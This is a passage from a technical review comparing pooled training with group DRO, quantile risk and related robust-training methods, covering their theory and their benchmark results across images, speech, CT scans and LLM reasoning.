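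A simpler version fits one bell curve to all the risks. The estimated quantile is then their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The multiple is 0 at $\alpha=0.5$, 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.33 at 0.99, so high values of $\alpha$ penalise differences between environments. As a result, the estimate can rise when one environment improves and none gets worse. If the risks in two environments are 0.10 and 0.30, the estimate at $\alpha=0.99$ is 0.53. If the first risk falls to zero and the second stays the same, the estimate rises to 0.64. Eastwood and colleagues want some pressure towards equal risks, because it can discourage a model from using misleading cues.

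They also prove that, with enough environments and enough data in each, the estimated quantile is close to the true one for every predictor in the model class. The result doesn't restrict how the environments may differ, but it needs a lot of them. To see why, suppose a finished model would fail at one hospital in ten. The chance that it succeeds at all five hospitals picked at random is $0.9^5$, or 59%. It takes 29 hospitals to bring that chance below 5%.

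The main assumption is that training and test environments are independent draws from the same distribution. Eastwood and colleagues accept that this is rarely true, since hospitals share funders and service providers. They suggest collecting data to fit the assumption by picking 100 American hospitals at random, labeling data from each, training with the desired $\alpha$ and deploying the model in every hospital in the country. The model should then succeed in roughly a fraction $\alpha$ of them, though hospitals that open later may be different. If a developer only has data from four hospitals that volunteered, $\alpha$ still controls how cautious the training is, but it isn't a reliable probability. Even with a random sample, a model that succeeds in 90% of hospitals may not succeed for 90% of patients.

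### Bounds for the average and for most environments

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, make the same assumption about how environments arise but study the average risk over them. (DG stands for domain generalisation.) Suppose there are $n$ training environments with $m$ examples each and a loss between 0 and 1. Let $\bar R(f)$ be the average risk over all possible environments and $\hat R(f)$ the average training loss. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every model in the class $\mathcal F$ satisfies

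$$\bar R(f)-\hat R(f)\;\le\; G(mn)+G(n),\qquad G(k)=2\,\mathrm{Rad}_k(\mathcal F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Rad}_k$ is the Rademacher complexity for a sample of size $k$, which measures how well models in the class can fit noise. A standard bound for a single environment adds only one term like $G$, which usually shrinks as the number of examples grows. The extra term $G(n)$ shrinks only as the number of environments grows, so more patients from the same hospitals would not reduce it. The risk of overfitting is therefore greater, and Li and colleagues conclude that a model for new environments should be simpler than one for familiar ones.

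They tested this with linear classifiers on image features from a pretrained network. A single setting controlled the strength of regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model simple. On all six datasets, the best strength was higher for an environment absent from training than for environments seen in training.

To get from the average to most environments, Li and colleagues use a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. For a new environment, with probability at least $1-\kappa$,

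$$R_e(f)\le\bar R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[R_e(f)\big]}$$

If a model's risk averages 0.10 across hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05, the inequality limits its risk to 0.25 in at least 90% of hospitals and to 0.60 in at least 99%. The limit grows without bound as $\kappa$ approaches zero, so the inequality can cover most environments but not all.

When the loss lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the risk cannot exceed its mean, so a bound on the average risk also limits the variance. Li and colleagues use this to obtain a bound for most environments that depends only on $\kappa$ and the average-case bound. Their bound increases with the average-case bound, so the same regularisation strength minimises both. In their experiments, the best regularisation strength for the worst held-out environment was very close to the best for the average.

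This result is useful for tuning how flexible a model should be, but it doesn't help with choosing how much weight each environment should get. Nor does it show that pooled and worst-case training lead to the same model. Two equally simple models can rank one way on average risk and the other way on maximum risk, as in the three-model example. The bounds are also very loose when there are few environments. With five environments and $\delta=0.05$, the square-root part of $G(n)$ alone is 1.82, although the risk cannot exceed 1. Reducing that part to 0.1 would take about 1,660 environments.

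### When reweighting changes nothing

Another argument for pooled training is that the alternatives often reach the same solution. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers every method that minimises a weighted average of the training losses, including those that change the weights at each step. Pooled training, balancing the groups and group DRO are all methods of this kind.

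The reasoning is simplest for a linear model with squared error and more parameters than training examples. If example $i$ has weight $q_i$, each gradient step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_i q_i\,x_i\,(x_i^\top\theta-y_i)$$

Every step adds some multiple of each input $x_i$ to the parameters. The weights affect the multiples, but the total movement from the starting point is always a linear combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels. Therefore, all weightings that bring the training error to zero from the same starting point reach the same parameters.

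For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with labels 1 and 0, and training starts from zero. Training reaches the solution (2/3, −1/3, 1/3) whether the two examples have equal weights or one counts a hundred times as much as the other, although the weights change the path and speed of training. The coefficients (1, 0, 0) also fit both labels, but training cannot reach them because they are not a linear combination of the inputs.

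Zhai and colleagues confirmed this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Pooled training, equal group weights and group DRO all converged to the same linear model. They also proved a similar result for neural networks with squared error. As the layers get wider, the predictions of a reweighted network and a pooled one converge, provided that the weights on the training examples settle at positive values and the learning rate is small. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction is again the same for all example weights.

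Regularisation helps only if it stops the model from fitting the training data. If a regularised wide network still reaches a training error below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of the unregularised pooled network by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. Sagawa and colleagues, working on CelebA, and Freni and colleagues, using random forests, likewise saw no advantage from worst-case training once the model fitted every training example.

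The theorems apply only to linear models and to extremely wide networks whose parameters barely move during training, and they assume that training runs to the end. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as group DRO can do better on some easy tasks when training stops early, and that a loss with a different shape can make the weights matter even for a model that fits all the training data. A tie between group DRO and pooled training also doesn't show that pooled training works well, because on CelebA both methods misclassified more than half of the worst group.

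### Results in new environments

The strongest support for pooled training comes from DomainBed, a benchmark that tests many methods on images from environments absent from training. Its creators, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, found that no specialised method reliably beat well-tuned pooled training. Eastwood and colleagues later added their own method to the comparison on five of the datasets, each of which has four or six environments. The test holds out one environment at a time and averages the accuracy over all the choices:

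| Dataset | Pooled training | Group DRO | Quantile risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 84.4% | 86.5% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 66.0% | 67.5% |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 43.2% | 47.8% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 33.3% | 41.0% |

Group DRO scored below pooled training on all five datasets. The differences on the first three were small, close to the variation between repeated runs, but on DomainNet group DRO was 7.6 points lower. Averaged over the five datasets, pooled training scored 63.3% and the quantile method 64.1%. CORAL, which makes the internal features of different environments more alike, did best with 64.6%, only 1.3 points above pooled training. The benchmark measures average accuracy, so it can't show whether group DRO helped in the hardest new environment.

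The wildlife photographs in *WILDS* allow a better test, because there are enough cameras to compare whole distributions of risk. Eastwood and colleagues trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48 others, with 182 species to tell apart. The table gives the risk at the test cameras:

| Method | Average | Median | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
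| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile risk, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile risk, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile risk, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO had a higher risk than pooled training even at the worst new camera, so concentrating on the hardest known cameras did not protect against hard unknown ones. But the most cautious quantile setting beat pooled training on both measures, with by far the lowest risk at the worst camera and a lower average risk. The lower average is surprising, since pooled training targets an average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras in *WILDS* are harder than the training ones. The last column also depends on a single camera, and the risk there doesn't fall steadily as caution increases. It was 5.45 at $\alpha=0.75$.

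Their other *WILDS* test, on the properties of molecules, has 44,930 training environments and 43,793 test environments. Pooled training had the lowest average risk, 0.051, compared with 0.053 for the quantile method at $\alpha=0.99$. The quantile method lowered the 90% quantile from 0.13 to 0.11 and the worst risk from 16.04 to 7.16. As intended, it gave a much better tail with a slightly higher average. However, the environments contain only 3.6 molecules on average, so the worst risk may come from one or two badly predicted molecules.

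How researchers choose hyperparameters can matter as much as the objective. Researchers using DomainBed usually tune on held-out examples from the training environments. Li and colleagues compared this with tuning on a whole environment left out of training, again with linear classifiers. Leaving out an environment gave higher accuracy in 8 of 11 comparisons and was at most 0.2 points worse in the other three. The largest gain was on TerraIncognita, where accuracy rose from 38.8% to 45.4%. This gain is larger than most of the differences between methods in the DomainBed table, which used held-out examples for tuning.

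Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had recommended the opposite. Li and colleagues blame noisy tuning, since 20 trials are too few to find good settings for a deep network. They also measured the complexity of small networks, each trained with either pooled training or one of seven specialised methods. Accuracy in new environments depended heavily on complexity, and stopping pooled training at different points gave a similar range of accuracy to the specialised methods. This suggests that some published gains come from better-chosen complexity, and that pooled training could achieve them too.

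### Results for known groups

The picture is different when the test data contain the same groups as the training data. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compare methods on six such datasets, with many of the figures taken from a 2023 benchmark. Besides the bird photographs (Waterbirds), CelebA and MultiNLI, these include MetaShift, with cats and dogs in different settings, and CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and the groups depend on the identities mentioned. The sixth consists of digits with artificial colours. Worst-group accuracy on the other five was:

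| Dataset | Pooled training | Balanced resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 87.4% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift | 82.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 73.3% | 70.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 72.3% | 76.0% |

Group DRO beat ordinary pooled training on all five datasets, by between 3 and 26 points. Resampling achieved at least 90% of that gain on the three image datasets in the table and did better than group DRO on CivilComments. Group DRO had a clear advantage over resampling only on MultiNLI. With group DRO, average accuracy fell by 3.7 points on CelebA and 3.6 on CivilComments, but hardly changed on MultiNLI.

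To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, provide a second comparison, partly from the original papers. Their pooled baseline uses longer training and, for images, more varied copies of the training pictures. They also include last-layer retraining, which trains a network on the pooled data and then refits only its final layer on a small balanced set. The worst-group accuracies are:

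| Dataset | Stronger pooled training | Group reweighting | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.9% | 87.6% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 66.5% | 84.3% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| CivilComments | 69.4% | 72.0% | 70.1% | 70.0% |
| MultiNLI | 66.5% | 69.6% | 74.7% | 77.7% |

Here group DRO beats simple reweighting by 4 to 8 points on three datasets and again trails it on CivilComments, where the margins of error overlap. Last-layer retraining is within two points of group DRO except on MultiNLI. A network trained on pooled data therefore seems to learn most of the features that the small groups need, and the main problem seems to be how its last layer uses them. This supports a modified case for the average, in which developers train on all the data and balance the groups at the end.

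Better pooled training sometimes closes the gap without any balancing. On CivilComments, the stronger baseline is only 0.6 points behind group DRO. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, the stronger recipe raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.6%, about the same as the specialised methods in that comparison. But on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, it remains 11 to 22 points behind group DRO, so careful tuning is not enough when a cue that helps on some groups is misleading on others.

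Newer methods build on both worst-case and average training. Park and colleagues keep the worst-group loss and add a penalty on features that differ between groups with the same label. Their method scores higher than group DRO on all six of their datasets. To and colleagues start with a network trained on pooled data and replace its last layer with 15 varied classifiers, whose predictions are combined by vote. Using group labels only on the validation data, their method reaches 94.1% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, but it scores below group DRO on MultiNLI.

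Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 78.6% in one of these tables and 91.4% in the other. Training and tuning can evidently affect accuracy more than the choice of method does, so only figures from the same table, and preferably the same code, are good evidence about the objective.

### Changes inside the smallest group

Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of the groups, but assumes that each group stays the same inside. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested what happens when it doesn't. From the blond men in CelebA, its smallest group, they used only those without glasses for training and only those with glasses for testing, leaving the other groups alone. These are the worst-group accuracies:

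| Method | Original test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| Method of Jo and colleagues | 90.4% | 72.1% |

After the shift, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by almost 30 points, while its average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%. Last-layer retraining, which balances the groups, lost about as much in the worst group. The new method, which resembles Konti and colleagues' combination of group mixtures and Wasserstein balls, trains on slightly altered versions of each example's internal features. It allows larger alterations in smaller groups, because a few hundred examples don't represent the whole group well. It still lost 18 points. The shifted test did not include pooled training, so we can't tell how much of group DRO's usual advantage survives.

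The effect depends on the shift. In Waterbirds, Jo and colleagues restricted waterbirds on land to waterfowl in training and to seabirds in testing. This shift lowered Group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points, from 94.1% after label correction to 91.7%. Accuracy had first seemed to rise because the original data mislabeled three landbird species, which put the unshifted figure at 90.6%.

Very small groups are a related problem, since a few examples can't represent all the variation in a group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) cut most of their datasets to 800 training images, with 8 in each minority group. On one set of tissue slides, where colour cast nearly always matched the label, a pooled network reached 99.0% accuracy on the validation data but 9.2% in the worst test group. Group DRO raised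 worst-group accuracy to 53.9%, and last-layer retraining raised it to 23.0%. Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than last-layer retraining in seven of nine tests.

Delzer and Bender tested both methods under unfavourable conditions. They applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the misleading cue, and for most datasets they gave last-layer retraining only 32 images, all of which the network had seen before. The results suggest that balancing is much less attractive when the smallest group is tiny, because every other group must be cut to the same size. They are weaker evidence about how either method performs in its normal form.

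### What worst-group accuracy can show

Worst-group accuracy reveals failures that an overall average hides, but it is still an average within each group. The 89.3% accuracy for blond men in CelebA could not reveal a problem with blond men with glasses, because nobody had made them a separate group. The objection that defenders of the worst case raise against pooled accuracy therefore also applies to accuracy within each group. A high worst-group score is evidence only about the groups that someone labeled, under the conditions in the test data.

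Group labels also take work to collect, and methods differ in how many they need. Group DRO needs one for every training example and for the validation data. Last-layer retraining can work with labels on the validation data alone, but removing those can lower its accuracy substantially. To and colleagues report that one version scored 86.3% on CelebA with these labels and 73.7% without any, while on Waterbirds the labels made no difference.

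Delzer and Bender tried to obtain the labels automatically, with a tool that sorts images by which parts influenced the network's decision. The tool worked well when the cue was background brightness but produced no usable groups when the cue was gender. On a second version of the tissue slides, replacing the true labels with automatic ones lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 75.6% to 38.6%, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%.

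Even with correct labels, a developer has to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. Jo and colleagues follow the usual practice of picking the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. That works if the validation data contain enough examples from the smallest group. Delzer and Bender allowed two images per minority group, so accuracy in such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a developer could easily choose the wrong version of a good method. On a version of CelebA where the task was to detect smiles, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true labels and 40.8% with the less accurate automatic ones. Delzer and Bender attribute reversals of this kind to unreliable model selection.

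The test data can also be too small. In one of the hair-colour tests by Delzer and Bender, the smallest group has 165 test images, so an accuracy of about 40% has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The uncorrected network scored 40.6%, last-layer retraining 41.8% and group DRO 43.0%, and these differences are too small to rank the methods. To and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of exactly 33.3% for several methods on NICO++, an image dataset with many small groups, and exactly 50.0% for their own method, with no variation between runs. Such round fractions suggest that the worst group contained only a few test images. If so, one or two images could account for the whole improvement.

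## Can losses in different environments be compared?

Every objective described so far, except the plain average, compares a number across environments, and the environments where it is highest have the most influence on training. If that number is raw risk, it can be high because of noisy labels, poor equipment or the scale of the loss, and no choice of weights will change any of these.

The three hospitals from earlier show how far this can distort a model. Their coefficients are (2, 1) at A, (2, −1) at B and (0.2, 0) at C. Suppose each supplies a third of the data, and the variance of the label noise is 9 at A and 1 at the other two. A model's risk at a hospital is then the squared distance between its coefficients and the hospital's own, plus the noise variance. No model can have a risk below 9 at A. A's own coefficients reach that limit and have lower risks at B and C, so they are the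 worst-case solution:

| Coefficients | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0), pooled | 10.36 | 2.36 | 2.44 | 5.05 |
| (2, 1), smallest largest risk | 9 | 5 | 5.24 | 6.41 |
| (0.2, 0), maximin effect | 13.24 | 5.24 | 1 | 6.49 |
| (1.38, 0), minimax regret | 10.39 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 5.05 |

Compared with the pooled fit, minimising the largest risk lowers the risk at A by 1.36 but raises it by 2.64 at B and 2.80 at C. The maximin effect and the regret solution do not change, because both objectives subtract the noise.

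A hospital gains influence gradually as its noise increases. Raising A's noise variance from 1 to 3 moves the worst-case answer from (1.38, 0) to (1.66, 0.50). At a variance of 5.24 or more, the answer is (2, 1), and deleting the data from B and C would leave the model unchanged.

Group DRO's weight updates don't account for this. At (2, 1), A's risk is still 3.76 above C's, and each update multiplies the ratio of A's weight to C's by exp(step size × gap). With a step size of 0.1, twenty updates multiply the ratio by about 1,800, even though the model can't improve any further at A.

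*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) reports an experiment designed to produce this failure. The training data had two majority groups of 450 examples each and a minority group of 100, with 20% of the labels flipped in one majority group. The model could not memorise the flipped labels, so that group's loss stayed the highest and group DRO trained on it alone. The test labels were correct, so the noise made this group look harder than it would be in use. An alternative method that accounts for how groups affect one another did not concentrate on the noisy group and had a lower worst-case error. Its learned parameters also varied less across six runs, with a variance of 0.32 compared with 1.88 for group DRO. A similar test with a deep network and handwritten digits showed the same pattern.

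### Data from deficient equipment

Data from poor equipment, such as the bad cameras Słowik and Bottou describe, cause the same problem. In the hospital example, the risks at B and C could both rise to 9 without affecting the objective. Słowik and Bottou accept that a developer may have to reduce the weight of such data, but they would rather fix the data collection.

When the source of the noise can be repaired, repairing it can reduce risk more than worst-case training does. Suppose A's noise is high because the instrument that records the outcome is faulty, and a new one would reduce the noise variance from 9 to 1. The pooled model's risk at A would then fall from 10.36 to 2.36. This reduction of 8 is almost six times the gain from worst-case training, and it doesn't raise the risk at B or C.

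The argument depends on knowing that the equipment is at fault. A high risk alone doesn't show this, and developers who assume the equipment is to blame may give up on an environment that training could have improved.

### A loss that grows with the length of a recording

Subtracting the best achievable risk removes the loss caused by noise, but it doesn't put losses on the same scale. Suppose recordings in one language are twice as long as in another, and a speech recogniser does equally well on each second of audio. If the avoidable and unavoidable parts of the loss both double, the language with longer recordings still has twice the avoidable loss after the subtraction.

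Bartelds and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied group DRO to speech recognition in several languages. As described earlier, long recordings gave Spanish a large weight although the models recognised it well. Short recordings may have the opposite effect, giving too little weight to a language the models recognise poorly. In one set of six languages, Min Nan had the shortest recordings, at 2.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.6 for Romanian. It was also the hardest language for one of the two models, and group DRO raised its error rate from 60.8% to 86.6%. Min Nan probably received too little weight because its short recordings kept its loss low.

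The CTC-DRO method changes both the losses and the weight update. To make the losses more comparable, it builds each training batch from one language and adds recordings until the batch holds about 50 seconds of audio, which takes about 19 recordings in Min Nan or 4 in Romanian. It then sums the losses in the batch instead of averaging them, so each language's total covers about the same amount of audio. It updates the weights only after every language has had at least one batch.

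The new update also slows the growth of weights that are already large. If $L_e$ is the loss in language $e$, $q_e$ its weight and $\eta_q$ the step size, the method computes

$$q'_e=q_e\exp\left(\frac{\eta_q L_e}{q_e+\alpha}\right)$$

and rescales the results to sum to one. The only difference from group DRO is the division by $q_e+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If the losses stayed fixed, the weights would stop changing once $L_e/(q_e+\alpha)$ was the same for every language. With $m$ languages that all have positive weight, this gives

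$$q_e=(1+m\alpha)\frac{L_e}{\sum_j L_j}-\alpha$$

Suppose two languages have fixed losses of 120 and 100. Group DRO would eventually give the first language all the weight, because its loss is always higher. With $\alpha=0.1$, the smoothed weights settle at 0.55 and 0.45, and with $\alpha=1$ they settle at 0.64 and 0.36. If the losses are 300 and 100, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 with $\alpha=0.1$, but with $\alpha=1$ the first language gets all the weight. A large $\alpha$ therefore makes the method behave like group DRO. At any setting, the update depends on the size of a loss, whatever its cause, so a noisy language still gets extra weight.

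#### Results

Bartelds and colleagues tested the method on five sets of six languages, each mixing easy, intermediate and hard languages. They used two existing speech recognisers, MMS and XLS-R, each pretrained on more than 400,000 hours of speech. In ten settings, every language had one hour of further training data. Four more settings used all the available data for two of the sets, so some languages had much more than others.

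The error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct transcript, so it can exceed 100%. The table gives the rate in the hardest language for five of the 14 settings, with the average over the six languages in brackets:

| Hardest language, model and data | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Nan, MMS, one hour each | 60.8% (23.4%) | 86.6% (30.5%) | 56.8% (22.9%) |
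| Khmer, XLS-R, one hour each | 33.2% (17.0%) | 38.0% (25.1%) | 32.2% (17.7%) |
| Japanese, MMS, one hour each | 90.0% (26.0%) | 62.2% (29.2%) | 57.5% (24.3%) |
| Cantonese, MMS, all data | 66.9% (19.5%) | 105.4% (38.8%) | 48.1% (16.4%) |
| Cantonese, XLS-R, all data | 97.2% (28.0%) | 102.9% (44.0%) | 51.4% (18.8%) |

Relative to ordinary training, group DRO raised the worst language's error rate in 7 of the 14 settings, by up to 57.5%, and raised the average error rate in all 14. Its weights swung between near zero and near one, and a single language had almost all the weight for long periods. CTC-DRO had the lowest worst-language error in every setting and the lowest average error in 13. Its largest relative reduction in worst-language error was 47.1%, for Cantonese with XLS-R.

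The smaller gains are less certain, because most settings had only one training run per method. Bartelds and colleagues repeated the tests with four random seeds on the two sets where CTC-DRO had helped least. In the set with Min Nan, CTC-DRO reduced XLS-R's average worst-language error from 76.4% to 58.6% and helped with all four seeds. In the set with Khmer, it helped with only two of the four seeds for each model, and XLS-R's average worst-language error rose from 33.2% to 34.7%.

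Error rates also rose in some languages. In the set with Japanese, CTC-DRO raised MMS's error rate from 5.4% to 10.9% in German and from 30.2% to 39.2% in Hebrew. The average still fell, because the error rate in Japanese dropped by more than 30 points. In a test with 18 languages, XLS-R's highest error rate for any language fell from 94.9% (Mandarin) to 86.2% (Khmer), but the rate for Khmer had risen from 67.7%.

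#### What each change contributes

Bartelds and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn, using the set with Japanese. The figures are again the worst-language error, with the average in brackets:

| Version | MMS | XLS-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.0% (26.0%) | 114.8% (29.9%) |
| CTC-DRO | 57.5% (24.3%) | 71.5% (23.8%) |
| Without length matching | 84.6% (29.5%) | 115.2% (50.6%) |
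| Without smoothing | 102.1% (97.9%) | 194.2% (61.4%) |

Both parts are necessary here, and smoothing matters more. But the last row may exaggerate how much smoothing matters. The method sums losses over a batch, so they are several times larger than the averages that ordinary group DRO uses. At the same step size, the unsmoothed weights may have changed too quickly.

One alternative is to divide each recording's loss by its length. Bartelds and colleagues tried this with MMS on the set with Min Nan, where plain group DRO had a worst-language error of 86.6%. Dividing by the length of the audio raised the error to 91.5%, and dividing by the length of the transcript raised it to 170.7%. They explain that dividing by length also reduces the effect of long recordings on the model's parameters, even though long recordings contain more information. These results don't rule out dividing by length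 only when setting the weights and leaving the training loss unchanged, which is closer to what length-matched batches do.

### Limits on the environment weights

CTC-DRO's smoothing is one way to keep an environment from taking all the weight. A more common way is to penalise weights that are far from equal. With $m$ environments, the objective becomes

$$\min_f\max_q\Big\{\sum_e q_eR_e(f)-\tau\sum_e q_e\log(mq_e)\Big\}$$

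The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights and equal weights. It is zero when the weights are equal and grows as they become more concentrated. For a given model, the best weights are proportional to $\exp(R_e/\tau)$, so a very large $\tau$ makes them almost equal, and a very small $\tau$ brings the objective close to the worst-case loss.

In the hospital example, $\tau=10$ gives coefficients of about (1.55, 0.25) and risks of 9.76 at A, 2.77 at B and 2.88 at C. This does much less damage than the worst-case solution. But A still has half the weight, compared with about a third if all the hospitals were equally noisy. The penalty limits how much noise can distort the model, but it also limits the response to avoidable error in the same way.

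*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) studies a penalty of this kind for a single-neuron model, allowing for both incorrect labels within groups and changes in the groups' proportions. Limiting group weights alone would not deal with incorrect labels, because a group can contain both mislabelled examples and correctly labelled ones the model should learn.

If the groups are unknown, worst-case methods have to emphasise individual examples, and these may be mislabelled. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) allows only simple rules for choosing the examples. A rule that uses a few features can pick out waterbirds on land, but not randomly flipped labels. The paper compares this method with JTT, which gives more weight to examples that an initial model misclassifies. The two performed about equally well on clean data, but the constrained method had much better worst-group performance when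 random label noise was added to the bird and celebrity photographs. In an accompanying test, JTT mainly gave weight to noisy examples, which the model then memorised. The restriction helps only when a simple rule describes the neglected group.

#### A study of CT scans

Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, apply a penalty towards equal weights to chest scans. One task is to detect COVID-19 in scans from four medical centres. Each centre's score is the average of two F1 scores, one for scans with COVID-19 and one for scans without it. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Plain group DRO averaged 0.817 across the centres. With the penalty, the average was 0.824 at a strength of 0.1, 0.726 at 0.3 and 0.835 at 0.5. A standard loss that emphasises poorly classified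 examples averaged 0.827.

These results are weak evidence that the penalty helps. As the paper describes the algorithm, the update to the group weights uses only the group losses. The penalty appears in the loss that trains the model, but it depends only on the group weights, so its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is zero. If the code follows this description, the penalty can affect the model only indirectly, for example through the validation loss that determines when training stops. The increase from 0.726 to 0.835 could then be mostly random variation.

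The other task has four diagnoses, and the groups are the eight combinations of sex and diagnosis. Only five training scans are of women with squamous cell carcinoma, a type of lung cancer. The F1 score for this group was 0.25 with class-weighted training and 0.53 with plain group DRO, which suggests that group weights can help a neglected group. With a penalty added, the score was 0.33, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.32 as the penalty strength increased from 0.1 to 1. The validation set has 155 scans for all eight groups, so a few scans could account for much of this variation.

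The COVID-19 task also shows how a metric can make an environment look hard. One centre scored only 0.489 with the best model, while the others scored 0.92 or more. The low-scoring centre's validation data contain 45 scans without COVID-19 and none with it. The F1 score for COVID-19 is therefore zero even for a perfect model, which limits the centre's score to 0.5. A model that classifies 43 of the 45 scans correctly scores 0.489, so the low score corresponds to an accuracy of about 96%, similar to that at the other centres. Johnny and colleagues suggest that the centre's scanner or imaging protocol differs from the rest, but the lack of COVID-19 scans is enough to explain the score.

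The same count casts doubt on the comparison with earlier systems. One of them has a reported score of 0.512 at this centre, which is impossible on these 45 scans, so its developers must have tested it on different data.

### Problems that a model cannot solve

In language model training, an environment can be hard because the model cannot yet do the task at all. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* sorts mathematics problems into ten groups by how often the model has recently solved them in eight attempts, from less than 10% of the time to more than 90%. A problem moves between groups as the model improves.

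Giving the most weight to the hardest group sounds like a recipe for wasting effort on impossible problems. The training method prevents most of this, because it learns from differences between answers to the same problem. For each problem, the model writes several answers, and answer $j$ receives a reward $r_j$ of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The method then computes an advantage

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\bar r}{s+\varepsilon}$$

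where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one answer out of four is correct, its advantage is about 1.73 and the others have −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

The group weight multiplies the advantages, which are all zero for a problem with no correct answers, so the model learns nothing from that problem even at the maximum weight of 15. Such problems also don't attract weight the way a noisy hospital does, because the weights depend on the training loss and not on the failure rate. When all advantages are zero, the only loss left is a small penalty for drifting away from the original model. The paper reports that the weights shifted towards problems at the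 edge of what the model could do.

Impossible problems therefore do little direct harm, but they still use computing time, and the weights can't make them solvable. The paper's other method varies the number of attempts per problem between 2 and 12, while keeping the average at 4. More attempts can help with problems that the model solves only occasionally, but not with impossible ones. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one correct answer rises from 19% with 4 attempts to 46% with 12.

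Whether a problem is solvable also depends on the model. At the end of training with group weights, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, still had about 45% of the problems in the lowest group, while the model with 8 billion parameters had almost none. Most of the problems in the small model's lowest group were therefore hard for that model, not impossible.

Both methods improved results on a set of reasoning benchmarks. The share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose as follows:

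| Model size | Standard training | Group weights | Varying attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

These are averages from the best point of each training run, so they don't show whether the hardest group gained most. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with standard training, 37.7% with a simpler version of group DRO and 39.6% with the new weights. The simpler version concentrated on about 12 groups, while the new weights stayed spread over about 24.

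An incorrect answer key is more dangerous than an impossible problem. If the key is wrong, correct answers get no reward, but an incorrect answer that happens to match the key gets a large advantage. The group weight then amplifies this error. The paper lists sensitivity to reward errors as future work.

### Hard or neglected?

The examples so far support giving less weight to an environment with a high loss. The main objection is that some environments are hard because developers have neglected them, and discounting their losses repeats the neglect. For example, voice assistants that recognised an accent poorly drove away its speakers, which left less data for the next version. A developer who then trains a model on that accent alone will find a high error rate. Using that rate as the baseline makes the remaining avoidable error look small, even though more data might have lowered the baseline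 a great deal.

Słowik and Bottou recognise this danger. They say it can be right to favour groups that have been poorly served in the past, and warn that leaving a problem unsolved for a minority group exposes its members to discrimination in later applications too.

The speech experiments contain clear examples of neglect. With ordinary training on all the data, XLS-R had an error rate of 97.2% in Cantonese. CTC-DRO reduced this to 51.4% with the same model and data, so at least 45.8 points of the error were avoidable. In Japanese, even plain group DRO reduced MMS's error rate from 90.0% to 62.2%. Someone who had discounted these languages because their high losses seemed to reflect poor data or a language too hard for the model would have missed both improvements.

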